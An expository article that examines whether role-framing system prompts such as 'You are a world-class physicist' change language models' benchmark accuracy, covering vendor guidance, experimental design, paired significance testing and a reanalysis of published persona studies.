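# Role-framing system prompts: does telling a model it is an expert change its benchmark scores?

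## What a role-framing prompt is and how its effect is tested

A role-framing prompt, also called a persona prompt or role prompt, is an instruction that tells a large language model (a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next) who it is, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or "You are an expert in tax law." People use these prompts partly to set the tone of the answers and partly in the hope that more of the answers will be right. Researchers test whether the prompts improve answers by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions scored the same way each time. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly.

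A persona usually goes into the system prompt, text that a developer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. The system prompt applies to every turn, and users of a finished product normally never see it. Google's manual page for developers, *Use system instructions*, lists a persona or role as the first use, ahead of output format, style and the rules of the task. Elsewhere, Google gives the example of Captain Barktholomew, a pirate dog from the 1700s who knows nothing of later times and ends every message with "woof!". A persona like this plainly changes how a model writes, but it is harder to find out whether it changes how often the model is right.

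### A ladder of wordings

Persona prompts combine three elements: a role, which names a job or identity; a claim of skill, which states or implies how good the model is at that job; and praise, which expresses esteem but carries no information about the task. The wordings below range from no persona to one described in superlatives.

| Wording | Role | Claim of skill | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | None | None | None |
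| "You are a helpful assistant" | Generic | None; "helpful" describes a manner | Slight |
| "You are a physicist" | Specific | Implied by the job | None |
| "You are a world-class physicist" | Specific | Explicit and high | Some |
| "You are the best scientist in the world" | Broad | Explicit and highest | Superlative |

Some of the prompts differ from the previous one in more than one way. "World-class" both claims more skill and praises the model. The last prompt adds more praise but also widens the field from physics to all of science, so a difference in scores between the last two prompts could come from either change. To isolate the effect of the superlative, a researcher would have to compare "a world-class physicist" with "the best physicist in the world".

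An expert persona describes the model as skilled in the subject of the test, so "You are a physicist" is an expert persona for a physics question but not for one about contract law. Inflated framing adds praise or a superlative to a persona prompt. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *Playing Pretend*, a technical report from the Wharton business school. Their expert prompts began "You are a world-class expert in", named a field, and credited the model with deep knowledge of all of it. They also tested low-ability personas, which imply little knowledge, including a layperson with no special training and a four-year-old "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

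Prompts in everyday use seldom assign a role and do nothing else. OpenAI offers developers a sample prompt that opens "You are a world class web developer" and then tells the model to write a private scoring rubric of five to seven categories and revise its work against it. A developer who gets better websites from that prompt can't tell whether the role or the rubric improved them.

### Where the practice came from and what developers advise

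Users began experimenting with expert personas soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular prompting guide, posted on Reddit in June 2023, that included the formula "Act as a {role}". Physicists write more correct physics than other people do, so a model that predicts likely text might produce better physics when the prompt tells it that it is a physicist. The argument seems weaker for prompts that praise the model, for example as the best scientist in the world, because few people who write correct physics describe themselves that way.

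The companies that make the models took up the advice, and one of them has since toned it down. In documentation that was online in November 2025, Anthropic called role prompting "the most powerful way to use system prompts" with its model Claude. The first benefit it listed was "Enhanced accuracy", in work such as legal analysis and financial modelling. Anthropic no longer claims that roles improve accuracy in the version of its *Prompting best practices* current in December 2026, which covers the Claude Fable 5.2 model. It now says a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone", and its sample persona is a modest one, a helpful coding assistant specialising in Python. On the same page, Anthropic still promises better accuracy from putting a few worked examples in the prompt.

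OpenAI's advice varies between guides. In its general guide, which uses GPT-6 Astra as its default model, OpenAI suggests opening the developer's instructions with an "Identity" section that covers purpose, communication style and goals. The same guide still includes the "world class web developer" sample, under a note about the older GPT-5. The template in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* starts with one or two sentences defining the model's role, including its function, context and job. The Decoder, a news site, reported this as a comeback for an idea once dismissed as outdated. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to its newest models as of December 2026, contains no advice to assign a role. Its sample prompts describe the desired behaviour, such as how to write for an outside audience or when to stop and ask.

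Google's list of best practices in January 2026 included "Assign a role", though Google classed a persona as an optional part of a prompt. (The item is missing from the list in a later copy of the page, possibly because of how that copy was stored.) Google also advises readers to "Define the persona" in *Working with Gemini Enterprise App*, a guide for business users that was online in November 2026, and gives a friendly customer service agent as the example. Google is blunter about praise than the other two. In the January text, it tells developers to remove "emotional appeals, flattery, or artificial pressure". According to Google, such language sometimes helped the first generation of models but no longer does, and in many cases it makes results worse. Google gives no figures for this and doesn't say whether "world-class" counts as flattery or as part of a role.

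Lennart Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers, told the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that people assumed at first that personas would really help, "but it matters less today". Meincke still calls personas "immensely useful" for shaping the kind of response a user gets.

Developers' demonstrations cannot establish whether a role changes a model's answers. Anthropic's older documentation showed two analyses by Claude of the same software licence. The one written without a role described the agreement as standard. The one written in the role of chief lawyer at a Fortune 500 company called the $500 cap on damages grossly inadequate and advised against signing. However, the second prompt also included a request for a professional opinion and the information that the software would run the company's core data infrastructure. That information makes a $500 cap look much worse, so the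 role may have contributed nothing.

### The basic experiment

A proper test changes the persona text and nothing else. The researcher takes one model and one benchmark, runs every question without a persona, runs every question again with the persona added, and scores both sets of answers by the same rule. The run without a persona is the baseline. Luz de Araujo and colleagues write the comparison in symbols. If $M(p,T)$ is the model's score on task $T$ under persona $p$, and $\varnothing$ stands for an empty persona, the effect is

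$$\mathrm{Adv}(p,T) = M(p,T) - M(\varnothing,T).$$

A model that scores 60% at baseline and 62% when told it is a physicist has gained two percentage points. That gain depends only on the discordant questions, a minority of the test, which the model gets right under one prompt and wrong under the other. Suppose that on a 198-question test, adding the persona changes 12 answers from wrong to right and 9 from right to wrong. The net gain is three questions, or 1.5 points, and randomness in how the model samples its words can produce a gap of that size even if the persona has no effect.

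The baseline needs as much care as the persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance and found that some well-known studies had no condition without a persona. Another study passed the persona's answers through a stronger model, which makes the comparison unequal. Published evaluations can also use a baseline prompt that already praises the model. For one of their benchmarks, Basil and colleagues ran the baseline under the default system prompt, "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly". That comparison therefore measures the effect of a world-class expert persona relative to a very intelligent assistant, which could well be smaller than its effect relative to no system prompt.

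Adding a persona can accidentally change other things, such as the prompt's length. Any added sentence shifts the model's predictions a little, whatever it means. One way to control for this is to test a placebo, a line of similar length that is irrelevant to the task. Luz de Araujo and colleagues included several, such as "Your favorite color is green."

The position of the persona matters too. A persona can go in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message, and OpenAI trains its models to prioritize developers' instructions over users', so the same sentence may carry different weight in the two places. The position can change even if the researcher's code stays the same. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI appends the text of its top-level "instructions" field after the user's input, so older code that puts the persona in that field places it after the question on the new model.

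Some designs also add an exchange before the question, in which the researcher assigns the role and the model accepts it in a few sentences. The model's context then contains this acceptance as well as the persona, so a fair baseline would need a comparable opening exchange.

Finally, the way answers are extracted can distort the scores. Researchers usually use a program that searches each reply for a pattern, such as "The answer is C", and compares the result with the answer key. A model playing a toddler might write "the big shiny one!" and lose the mark even if it has picked the right option. The persona would then have changed the score by changing the answer's format, which researchers would notice only by reading the raw replies.

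### The benchmarks that recur

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has about 14,000 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets 25% right. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten options per question, which lowers that rate to about 10%. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subject groups. Basil and colleagues used 300, from engineering, law and chemistry, partly because models scored a little lower in those fields, which left more room for a prompt to improve their scores.

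GPQA Diamond consists of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with or working towards a doctorate in the relevant field get about 65% right, and skilled non-experts with free use of the web get about 34%. Because the benchmark has so few questions, running it many times takes little compute, but each question is worth about half a percentage point.

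Two benchmarks use math word problems. The GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) test set contains 1,319 school-level problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. The model must produce a number instead of choosing an option, so guessing hardly helps. AQuA (Algebra Question Answering) contains algebra problems with five options each, and its usual test set has only 254 questions.

MT-Bench, by contrast, has 80 open-ended, two-part tasks in areas such as writing, role-play, reasoning and coding. Most of the tasks have no single correct answer. A judge model (a language model that rates another model's answers) scores each reply from 1 to 10. These scores cannot be read as accuracy, because a persona that makes answers sound more authoritative might raise them without making the answers more correct.

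### Chain of thought and kinds of model

A persona's effect on scores also depends on whether the model writes intermediate reasoning, called chain of thought, before its answer. A user can ask for this reasoning with a phrase such as "explain your reasoning step by step", and it often raises scores on arithmetic problems a good deal. This complicates persona experiments. If "You are a mathematics teacher" leads a model to write out its working, a higher score may come from the working rather than the persona, and a plain request for steps might have achieved as much.

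Three kinds of model differ in how they treat a role prompt. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may answer a question or add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. A chat-tuned model is further trained on instructions and dialogue, so it treats "You are a physicist" as an instruction to follow. A reasoning model is trained to produce a long chain of thought without being asked. OpenAI compares its reasoning models to a senior co-worker who needs only a goal, and its other models to a junior one who does best with explicit instructions. On that view, a persona helps a reasoning model less, at least where the benefit came from prompting the model to work step by step.

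The distinction affects which models the published evidence applies to. Luz de Araujo and colleagues searched the literature in October 2024, a month after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Of the 21 papers they kept, 15 had tested only OpenAI models, often identified only as "ChatGPT" or "GPT-3.5". Their own experiments used nine chat-tuned models, the largest with 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Basil and colleagues included reasoning models such as o3-mini and o4-mini. By December 2026, Anthropic no longer allowed users of Claude Fable 5.2 to turn reasoning off.

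## How large a difference chance alone can produce

If a model scores two points higher with a persona, the persona may have helped, or the difference may be due to chance. To judge which is more likely, a reader needs to know how many questions the model got right only with the persona, how many it got right only without it, and how many it answered in all.

### The paired comparison

As noted earlier, a persona's gain depends only on the discordant questions. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses handy names for them: a fix is a question that goes from wrong to right, and a break is one that goes from right to wrong. If a persona produces $b$ fixes and $c$ breaks on $n$ questions, then

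$$\text{gain} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

The standard error is the typical size of the gain that chance alone would produce. If the persona has no effect, each discordant question is as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss that adds or subtracts one. The sum of $b+c$ such tosses is typically about $\sqrt{b+c}$ away from zero. It is more than twice that far away only about 5% of the time, and by convention researchers call a result that large statistically significant. This comparison is McNemar's test. In the earlier example of 12 fixes and 9 breaks on 198 questions, the gain of 1.5 points is smaller than the standard error of 2.3 points.

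*Persona is a Double-Edged Sword* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2025) reports the percentages of fixes and breaks for four benchmarks: AQuA (algebra problems), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need common sense), Object Tracking (who holds what after a series of swaps) and Coin Flip (which side of a coin is up after a series of flips). The counts below are those percentages multiplied by the number of questions.

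| Benchmark | Questions | Fixed | Broken | Net gain (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 254 | 40 (15.75%) | 35 (13.78%) | +2.0 | 3.4 |
| StrategyQA | 2,290 | 282 (12.31%) | 236 (10.31%) | +2.0 | 1.0 |
| Object Tracking | 750 | 136 (18.13%) | 97 (12.93%) | +5.2 | 2.0 |
| Coin Flip | 500 | 20 (4.00%) | 90 (18.00%) | −14.0 | 2.1 |

On AQuA, the net gain of five questions is indistinguishable from zero. A fair coin tossed 75 times gives a split at least as uneven as 40 to 35 about 64% of the time. The data are consistent with any true effect from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 9, so the persona may still have had an effect. StrategyQA shows the same 2.0-point gain, but it has nine times as many questions, so its result is just statistically significant at the 5% level.

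The Coin Flip loss is more than six standard errors from zero, so chance variation in the answers can't explain it. But it may not be a general effect of personas. Kim and colleagues don't name the model behind these counts, and in their main results, no persona lowered any of the three models' Coin Flip scores by more than 5.4 points.

Two runs of a model without a persona would disagree on some questions. Kim and colleagues found that 13.78% of AQuA questions went from right to wrong when they added a persona, and they treat this as evidence that a persona sometimes degrades reasoning. To attribute those changes to the persona, they would have had to run the baseline twice and count how many questions went from right to wrong between those runs.

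### What a single run can detect

Passing the 5% threshold once is easier than finding a real effect dependably. If a persona's true gain is two standard errors, bad luck will pull the measured gain below the threshold about half the time. Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which requires a true gain of about 2.8 standard errors. If $d$ is the share of questions that are discordant, the smallest gain they can reliably detect is

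$$\delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{d/n}.$$

If a model's answers with and without the expert prompt differ in correctness on 20% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions in a single run, a researcher can reliably detect only gains of about 9 points or more. Detecting a 1-point gain when 10% of answers differ in correctness takes roughly 7,800 questions, about 40 times as many as GPQA Diamond contains.

| Test | Questions | Detectable gain, 10% discordant (points) | Detectable gain, 20% discordant (points) |
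|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| AQuA | 254 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro sample used by Basil and colleagues | 300 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, full | 12,032 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The right value of $d$ varies widely. It lies between 22% and 31% in the four comparisons by Kim and colleagues. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that the share of discordant questions between neighbouring models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard ranged from 0.4%, for two closely related models, to 26%.

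Comparisons of real models agree with this arithmetic. Kotawala compared five mid-sized models on four benchmarks of between 1,172 and 10,042 questions. All 23 gaps above 5 points were large enough to detect reliably, but none of the seven gaps of 2 points or less was. In one comparison on 10,042 questions, 295 were answered correctly by only the first model and 249 by only the second, a gap of 0.46 points. The probability of a gap that large by chance was 4.9% under one standard version of McNemar's test and 5.4% under another, on either side of the 5% threshold. Detecting such a gap reliably would take about 20,000 questions.

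Comparisons between prompts also become more precise with more test items. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a test of three prompts for classifying documents. The margin of error for differences between prompts was about 0.35 points with 38,377 documents and between 1.2 and 2.4 points with 1,001 documents.

All of these figures rely on the paired comparison. A researcher who has only the two total scores must use the unpaired formula, which allows for one set of questions being easier, even though both sets were the same. For the comparisons Kotawala studied, the unpaired formula typically requires about twice as many questions as the paired one.

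The formulas also assume that the questions are independent, meaning that a fix on one doesn't make a fix on another more likely. Personas may well violate this assumption. If "You are a physicist" helps only with physics, the fixes cluster in that subject, and a different mix of subjects would give a different gain. Kotawala found an extreme case on MMLU-Pro, where a 6.6-point gap between two models came mostly from particular subjects. If the questions were independent, 433 would have been enough to detect the gap. After allowing for the 14 subject groups, Kotawala estimated that it would take 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

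### What repeated runs fix

Two runs of the same prompt can also disagree on individual questions. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest of Anthropic's Opus 5 on 18 flawed problems, with the prompt unchanged. The model rejected nine of them as flawed in the first run and eight in the second, but its verdict changed on seven.

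Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured this inconsistency on a larger scale in Wharton's *Prompting Science Report 1*. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each GPQA Diamond question 100 times under each of four prompts. The answers varied even with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, set to zero. The share of questions that GPT-4o got right in at least 51 runs was 17.7 percentage points higher than the share it got right in all 100.

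The researchers also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". On one question, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 points between the two wordings, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. With 100 runs per wording, these differences are far too large to be due to chance. Across the whole benchmark, they nearly cancelled out. When a question counted as correct only if the model got it right in all 100 runs, the difference between the wordings was zero, with a margin of error of 4 points either way. So a prompt can reliably change a model's answers to particular questions without changing its overall score.

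Meincke and colleagues report in a footnote that removing the default system prompt, which calls the model "a very intelligent assistant", had no noticeable effect on average performance. This offers some reassurance about the comparison by Basil and colleagues, who later used the same line in a baseline. But the footnote gives no figures, and the margins for the other comparisons were about 2.5 to 6 points even after 100 runs, so an effect of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed.

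Those margins stay wide because repeated runs remove only one of two kinds of noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because the benchmark is only a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers both. For two prompts with $K$ runs each, the smallest gain a researcher can reliably detect is

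$$\delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + (\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/K}{n}}.$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much the answers to a single question vary under each prompt, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the prompt's true effect varies from question to question. More runs per question shrink only the $\sigma$ terms, so a researcher needs more questions to reduce the contribution of $\omega^2$.

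In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten cuts the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. (One of the example's variances is slightly too high; the correct value gives 12.9 and 6.8.) Even unlimited runs would not bring the gap below about 5.7 points. The example compares two different models whose scores on individual questions are only moderately correlated. One model's scores under two prompts would usually be more correlated, so the limit for a persona experiment should be lower, though still above zero.

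Data noise does not matter to someone who cares only about the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, and enough runs would show whether a persona changes the score on them. Wang argues that people rarely use a benchmark this way, because they want to know about the underlying ability. A persona that raises the average score by 2 points over 100 runs may therefore have a real effect on these questions but none on graduate-level science in general.

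Repeated runs are well worth doing. Wang finds that prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question, is usually larger than data noise, the variation that comes from which questions the benchmark includes. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant if researchers don't compare results question by question. Pairing the results this way lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

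Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested personas on the same 164 problems, with a stricter set of checks and one answer per problem. They combined personas with output formats and urgent wording, and report that in one family of models the combinations lowered scores by 3 to 12 points more than expected from the separate effects. A 3-point effect is about five problems, too few to rule out luck.

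### The best of many roles

Researchers often test a long list of personas and report the winner, which introduces another bias. Even if every persona is useless, some will have good luck, and the winner is the one that had the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the size of the effect. When $N$ equally good candidates compete, the winner's score is too high on average by

$$\text{standard error} \times m_N,$$

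where $m_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. It grows slowly, from about 1.5 for ten candidates to 2.5 for a hundred.

Suppose a researcher tests 162 roles on 2,410 questions, the numbers in a study of social roles by Zheng, Pei and colleagues. If 10% of the questions are discordant, the standard error for each role is $\sqrt{0.10/2410}$, or 0.64 points. With 162 candidates, $m_N$ is about 2.7, so the best of 162 roles with no real effect will appear to gain about 1.7 points.

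This calculation assumes that each role's luck is independent of the others'. Comparing every role with the same baseline run breaks that assumption, because a baseline that scores low by chance makes all the roles look better. When the baseline contributes half of the noise, as it would for roles that have no effect and are tested once each, the average lucky gain drops to about 1.2 points. Near-synonyms such as "doctor" and "physician" may also correct the same wrong answers and spoil the same right ones, in which case the list gives fewer independent chances of a lucky score than its length suggests.

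The same problem affects significance tests. With a 5% threshold, about eight of 162 roles with no real effect will show a significant effect in either direction. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 162 roles, this raises the gain needed for significance from 1.3 points to 2.3. Holm's method gives the same protection but is a little less strict, because it relaxes the threshold after each result that passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results a researcher reports, so it lets more findings through. Corrections also require more benchmark questions. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number needed.

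Whether a difference is statistically significant can depend on how researchers correct for multiple comparisons. Meincke and colleagues made 36 uncorrected comparisons between their four prompts, using two models and three standards of success. Twelve were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about two. Eleven of the twelve involved the prompt with formatting instructions. The other was a 6.6-point difference between "I order" and "Please" for GPT-4o-mini. If the two prompts had the same effect, a difference at least that large would occur 0.6% of the time. It is significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction but not under Bonferroni or Holm.

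A correction reduces false alarms, but the winning prompt's measured gain stays just as inflated. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends choosing a prompt on one set of data and measuring its performance on another. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), researchers searched for better prompts for checking AI-written clinical notes. The winning prompts gained 5 to 7 points on the 20 consultations used for the search. One of those gains rested on 8 wins against 3 losses, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 23% of the time. The improvement disappeared on 47 held-back consultations.

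## Experiments with roles written for each task

Some of the largest gains credited to role prompts come from studies in which researchers wrote a separate role for each benchmark. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) wrote roles for twelve reasoning benchmarks and tested them on a June 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model now long out of date.

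Kong and colleagues' prompts include more than a job title. For arithmetic, a user message tells the model that it is "an excellent math teacher" who always teaches problems correctly, and that the user is one of its students. The model then replies in character. Kong and colleagues sampled several replies, picked the one that seemed most immersed in the role, and placed the user message and that reply before every question. They compared the results with those from the question alone and from the question followed by "Let's think step by step", a well-known chain-of-thought prompt. The model answered each question once, at temperature zero.

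Some of the other roles were stranger. On Coin Flip, the model played the coin. On Object Tracking, it played a recorder whom the players had invited to write down their game. On Last Letter, which asks for the last letters of four names joined together, it played a teacher of that exercise. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column shows whether the model wrote out its reasoning on the bare question.

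| Benchmark | Questions | Bare question | "Step by step" | Role | Steps without being asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 600 | 97.3 | 95.0 | 97.0 | Yes |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 1,319 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 | Yes |
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 395 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 91.1 | Yes |
| AQuA (algebra) | 254 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 | Yes |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 508 | 98.2 | 96.9 | 98.0 | Yes |
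| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 1,000 | 75.3 | 76.3 | 83.8 | Yes |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 74.5 | 68.8 | 77.2 | Yes |
| StrategyQA | 2,290 | 66.0 | 65.8 | 67.0 | Yes |
| Date Understanding | 369 | 67.8 | 65.9 | 69.9 | Yes |
| Last Letter | 500 | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 | No |
| Coin Flip | 500 | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 | No |
| Object Tracking | 750 | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 | No |

With the role, accuracy rose on ten benchmarks and fell by 0.2 or 0.3 points on two where the model already scored above 97%. The average gain was 12.7 points, but about four-fifths of that came from Last Letter, Coin Flip and Object Tracking. The average gain on the other nine benchmarks was 3.2 points, about two-thirds of which came from AQuA and SVAMP.

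The AQuA gain amounts to 26 questions, or about three standard errors even if 30% of the answers differ in correctness between the two prompts. Chance would rarely produce a gain this large in a single comparison. The 2.2-point gain on GSM8K is less certain because it is slightly smaller than a single run on that test can reliably detect.

Kong and colleagues also tried the prompts on two open models. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters gained 5.0 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MultiArith and 0.1 on SVAMP. Llama 2 gained 7 points on Last Letter, where gpt-3.5-turbo had gained 60. The changes for Vicuna-33B ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.0.

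### Wording, praise and the choice of role

Kong and colleagues believed that a model does better the more deeply a prompt immerses it in its role. To test this, they built up the math teacher prompt in stages and tried each version on AQuA.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Questions gained over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 53.5% | |
| "You are a math teacher" | 57.1% | 9 |
| "An excellent math teacher" who always teaches correctly, with the user as a student | 60.2% | 8 |
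| The same description, which the model accepts in a reply | 61.4% | 3 |
| A warmer reply, one sentence longer | 63.8% | 6 |

The word "excellent" first appears halfway down the sequence, together with a statement that the teacher always gets problems right and a new role for the user. Any of these three changes could account for the eight extra correct answers, so the sequence doesn't isolate the effect of praise. The steps also can't be interpreted individually, because even the largest, 3.6 points, is too small to detect reliably in a single run on AQuA. The sentence added in the final row, "Let's dive into the world of mathematics and explore its wonders together!", contains no information about algebra.

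The researchers' main AQuA result, 63.8%, is the winning prompt's score on the same 254 questions they used to choose it, so part of that score is probably luck. They used the same prompt on the other five arithmetic benchmarks, where this bias should matter less, and the average gain there was 2.5 points.

Kong and colleagues also compared eight roles on AQuA and SVAMP, each with its own description and its own reply from the model.

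| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 75.3% |
| Math teacher | 63.8% | 83.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% | 82.3% |
| Police officer | 59.8% | 82.3% |
| Farmer | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| Doctor | 56.3% | 74.4% |
| Writer | 55.5% | 82.0% |
| Careless student | 51.6% | 68.7% |
| Math rookie | 45.3% | 72.9% |

The math teacher prompt scored highest on both tests, and the researchers interpret the results as a reason to choose a role with an advantage in the task. But most of the gain can't come from a claim of mathematical skill, because a farmer has no advantage in algebra and the farmer prompt still gained 6.3 points on AQuA and 6.9 on SVAMP, compared with 10.3 and 8.5 for the math teacher.

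The score difference between the bare question and the teacher and farmer prompts could come from several things the two prompts share. Both include an opening exchange in which the model promises to help. Both also flatter the role. The farmer, for example, is experienced and runs a farm that is doing very well. The police officer prompt also includes praise, for great contributions to public security. Kong and colleagues didn't test a farmer without compliments, or an opening exchange without a role, on these two benchmarks. The lowest scores are easier to explain, since the rookie prompt tells the model that it always makes mistakes in math.

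Kong and colleagues used Last Letter to test whether the extra length was responsible. Accuracy was 60.8% when the teacher prompt had no reply from the model and 84.2% with the chosen reply. Generic replies that were slightly longer, or up to twice as long, gave between 69.4% and 75.6%. Kong and colleagues concluded that immersion matters and length doesn't. The results rule out length as the whole explanation, but the chosen reply also restates the exercise, promising help with "concatenating the last letters of several words". Repeating the instructions might improve accuracy with or without a role. Even the generic replies added 9 to 15 points, so a good part of the benefit came from having any reply at all.

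### The role as a trigger for chain of thought

Kong and colleagues argue that a role prompt implicitly triggers chain of thought. Without a role prompt, the model usually showed little or no working on Last Letter, Coin Flip and Object Tracking. Asked for the last letters of "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian", it answered "saznln". When given the role of a teacher, it went through the names one by one and reached the correct answer, "sann".

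If that is how the role helped, asking for the steps should help too, and it did. "Let's think step by step" added 29 points on Last Letter, 44 on Coin Flip and 35 on Object Tracking, and it scored higher than the role on the last two. Kong and colleagues also had the model answer each question ten times and took the most common answer. The request for steps then scored 88.3% on Object Tracking, compared with 71.6% for the role. On Last Letter, the role still scored higher, with 92.0% compared with 88.6%. Asking for the steps could have given a user most of the benefit on these tasks without a role.

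Some of the role prompts are almost explicit requests for step-by-step reasoning. In the Object Tracking prompt, the recorder "will fully record the whole process" and then report who holds what. This is an instruction to write a chain of thought, and it would work just as well without the role.

Kong and colleagues make a stronger claim about the nine benchmarks where the model already showed its working. On these, asking for steps lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on average while the role raised it by 3.2, and they infer that the role improves the model's reasoning rather than only lengthening it. Their example is a word problem about Robin, who has 21 packages of gum and 45 of candy, each with nine pieces, and it asks only how many pieces of candy she has. The model counted the gum as well, with or without the request for steps, but gave the right answer, 405, when told it was a math teacher.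 One example can't show that the role generally stops a model from using irrelevant information. The researchers also didn't report results for a prompt that combined the role with the request for steps, which would show whether each adds to the other's effect.

The study by Kim and colleagues, cited earlier, is a useful check because it used the same twelve benchmarks with much simpler roles. Their fixed persona is one line in the system prompt, such as "You are a Math teacher", without compliments or an opening exchange. They averaged three runs on each of three models.

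For GPT-4, also in a June 2023 version, the fixed persona raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 points on the six arithmetic benchmarks and 15.0 points on the other six. All of the 15.0-point average comes from Last Letter, where accuracy rose from 19.8% to 92.6%, and Coin Flip, where it rose from 66.9% to 85.4%. On the remaining four, accuracy rose 1.9 points on CommonsenseQA but fell 2.0 on StrategyQA, 0.9 on Date Understanding and 0.5 on Object Tracking. A 5.0-point gain on AQuA accounts for nearly all of the arithmetic average.

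This pattern fits the trigger explanation well. An older model tended to answer Last Letter and Coin Flip questions at once, and a few lines of working make them easy. However, Kim and colleagues had no condition that asked for steps without a persona, so they can't show that the persona did more than such a request would have.

Both teams also tested versions of GPT-3.5, and comparing them gives some idea of how much depended on the role itself.

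| Task | Kong and colleagues: scenario and opening exchange | Kim and colleagues: one-line role |
|---|---|---|
| Last Letter | 23.8% to 84.2% (teacher) | 18.7% to 45.2% (software engineer) |
| Coin Flip | 55.2% to 89.4% (coin) | 47.5% to 51.6% (coin flip analyst) |
| Object Tracking | 38.7% to 67.7% (recorder) | 34.7% to 33.9% (recorder) |

Both teams called the model a recorder on Object Tracking. Accuracy rose by 29 points when the prompt also told the model to record the whole process, and fell by 0.8 points when it only named the role. The teams used different versions of the model and put the role in different places, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the simplest explanation is that most of the gain came from the instructions in the longer prompt.

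If the trigger explanation is right, a role should also do little for a model that reasons without being asked. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the third model that Kim and colleagues tested, scored 86.4% on Last Letter and 95.8% on Coin Flip with no persona. The fixed persona lowered those scores by 2.0 and 5.4 points, and lowered the model's average across all twelve benchmarks by about half a point.

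The same three researchers later tested the two-message prompts from the 2023 study on small open models. As Kim, Yang and Jung (2026), in *Persona Switch*, report, the prompts lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks for every model: by 5.1 points for Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), 2.8 for Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and 2.2 for Llama 3.1 (8 billion). On AQuA, where gpt-3.5-turbo had gained 10 points, the two Llama models lost 11.4 and 9.8. Object Tracking was an exception, with gains of 10.7 and 12.5 points for the Llama models. The recorder's instruction to write everything down may still have been useful there. (One appendix table prints the Last Letter prompt beside GSM8K and AQuA, but another gives the math teacher wording for AQuA, so this is probably a misprint.)

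An example from Llama 3.1 shows how a role can lead to a wrong answer. Given the names "Rich Parker Edward Milagros" and no persona, the model listed the last letter of each name and answered H-R-D-S. With the teacher prompt, which describes the exercise as making "a new word", it listed the same letters but gave the resulting word as "Hards".

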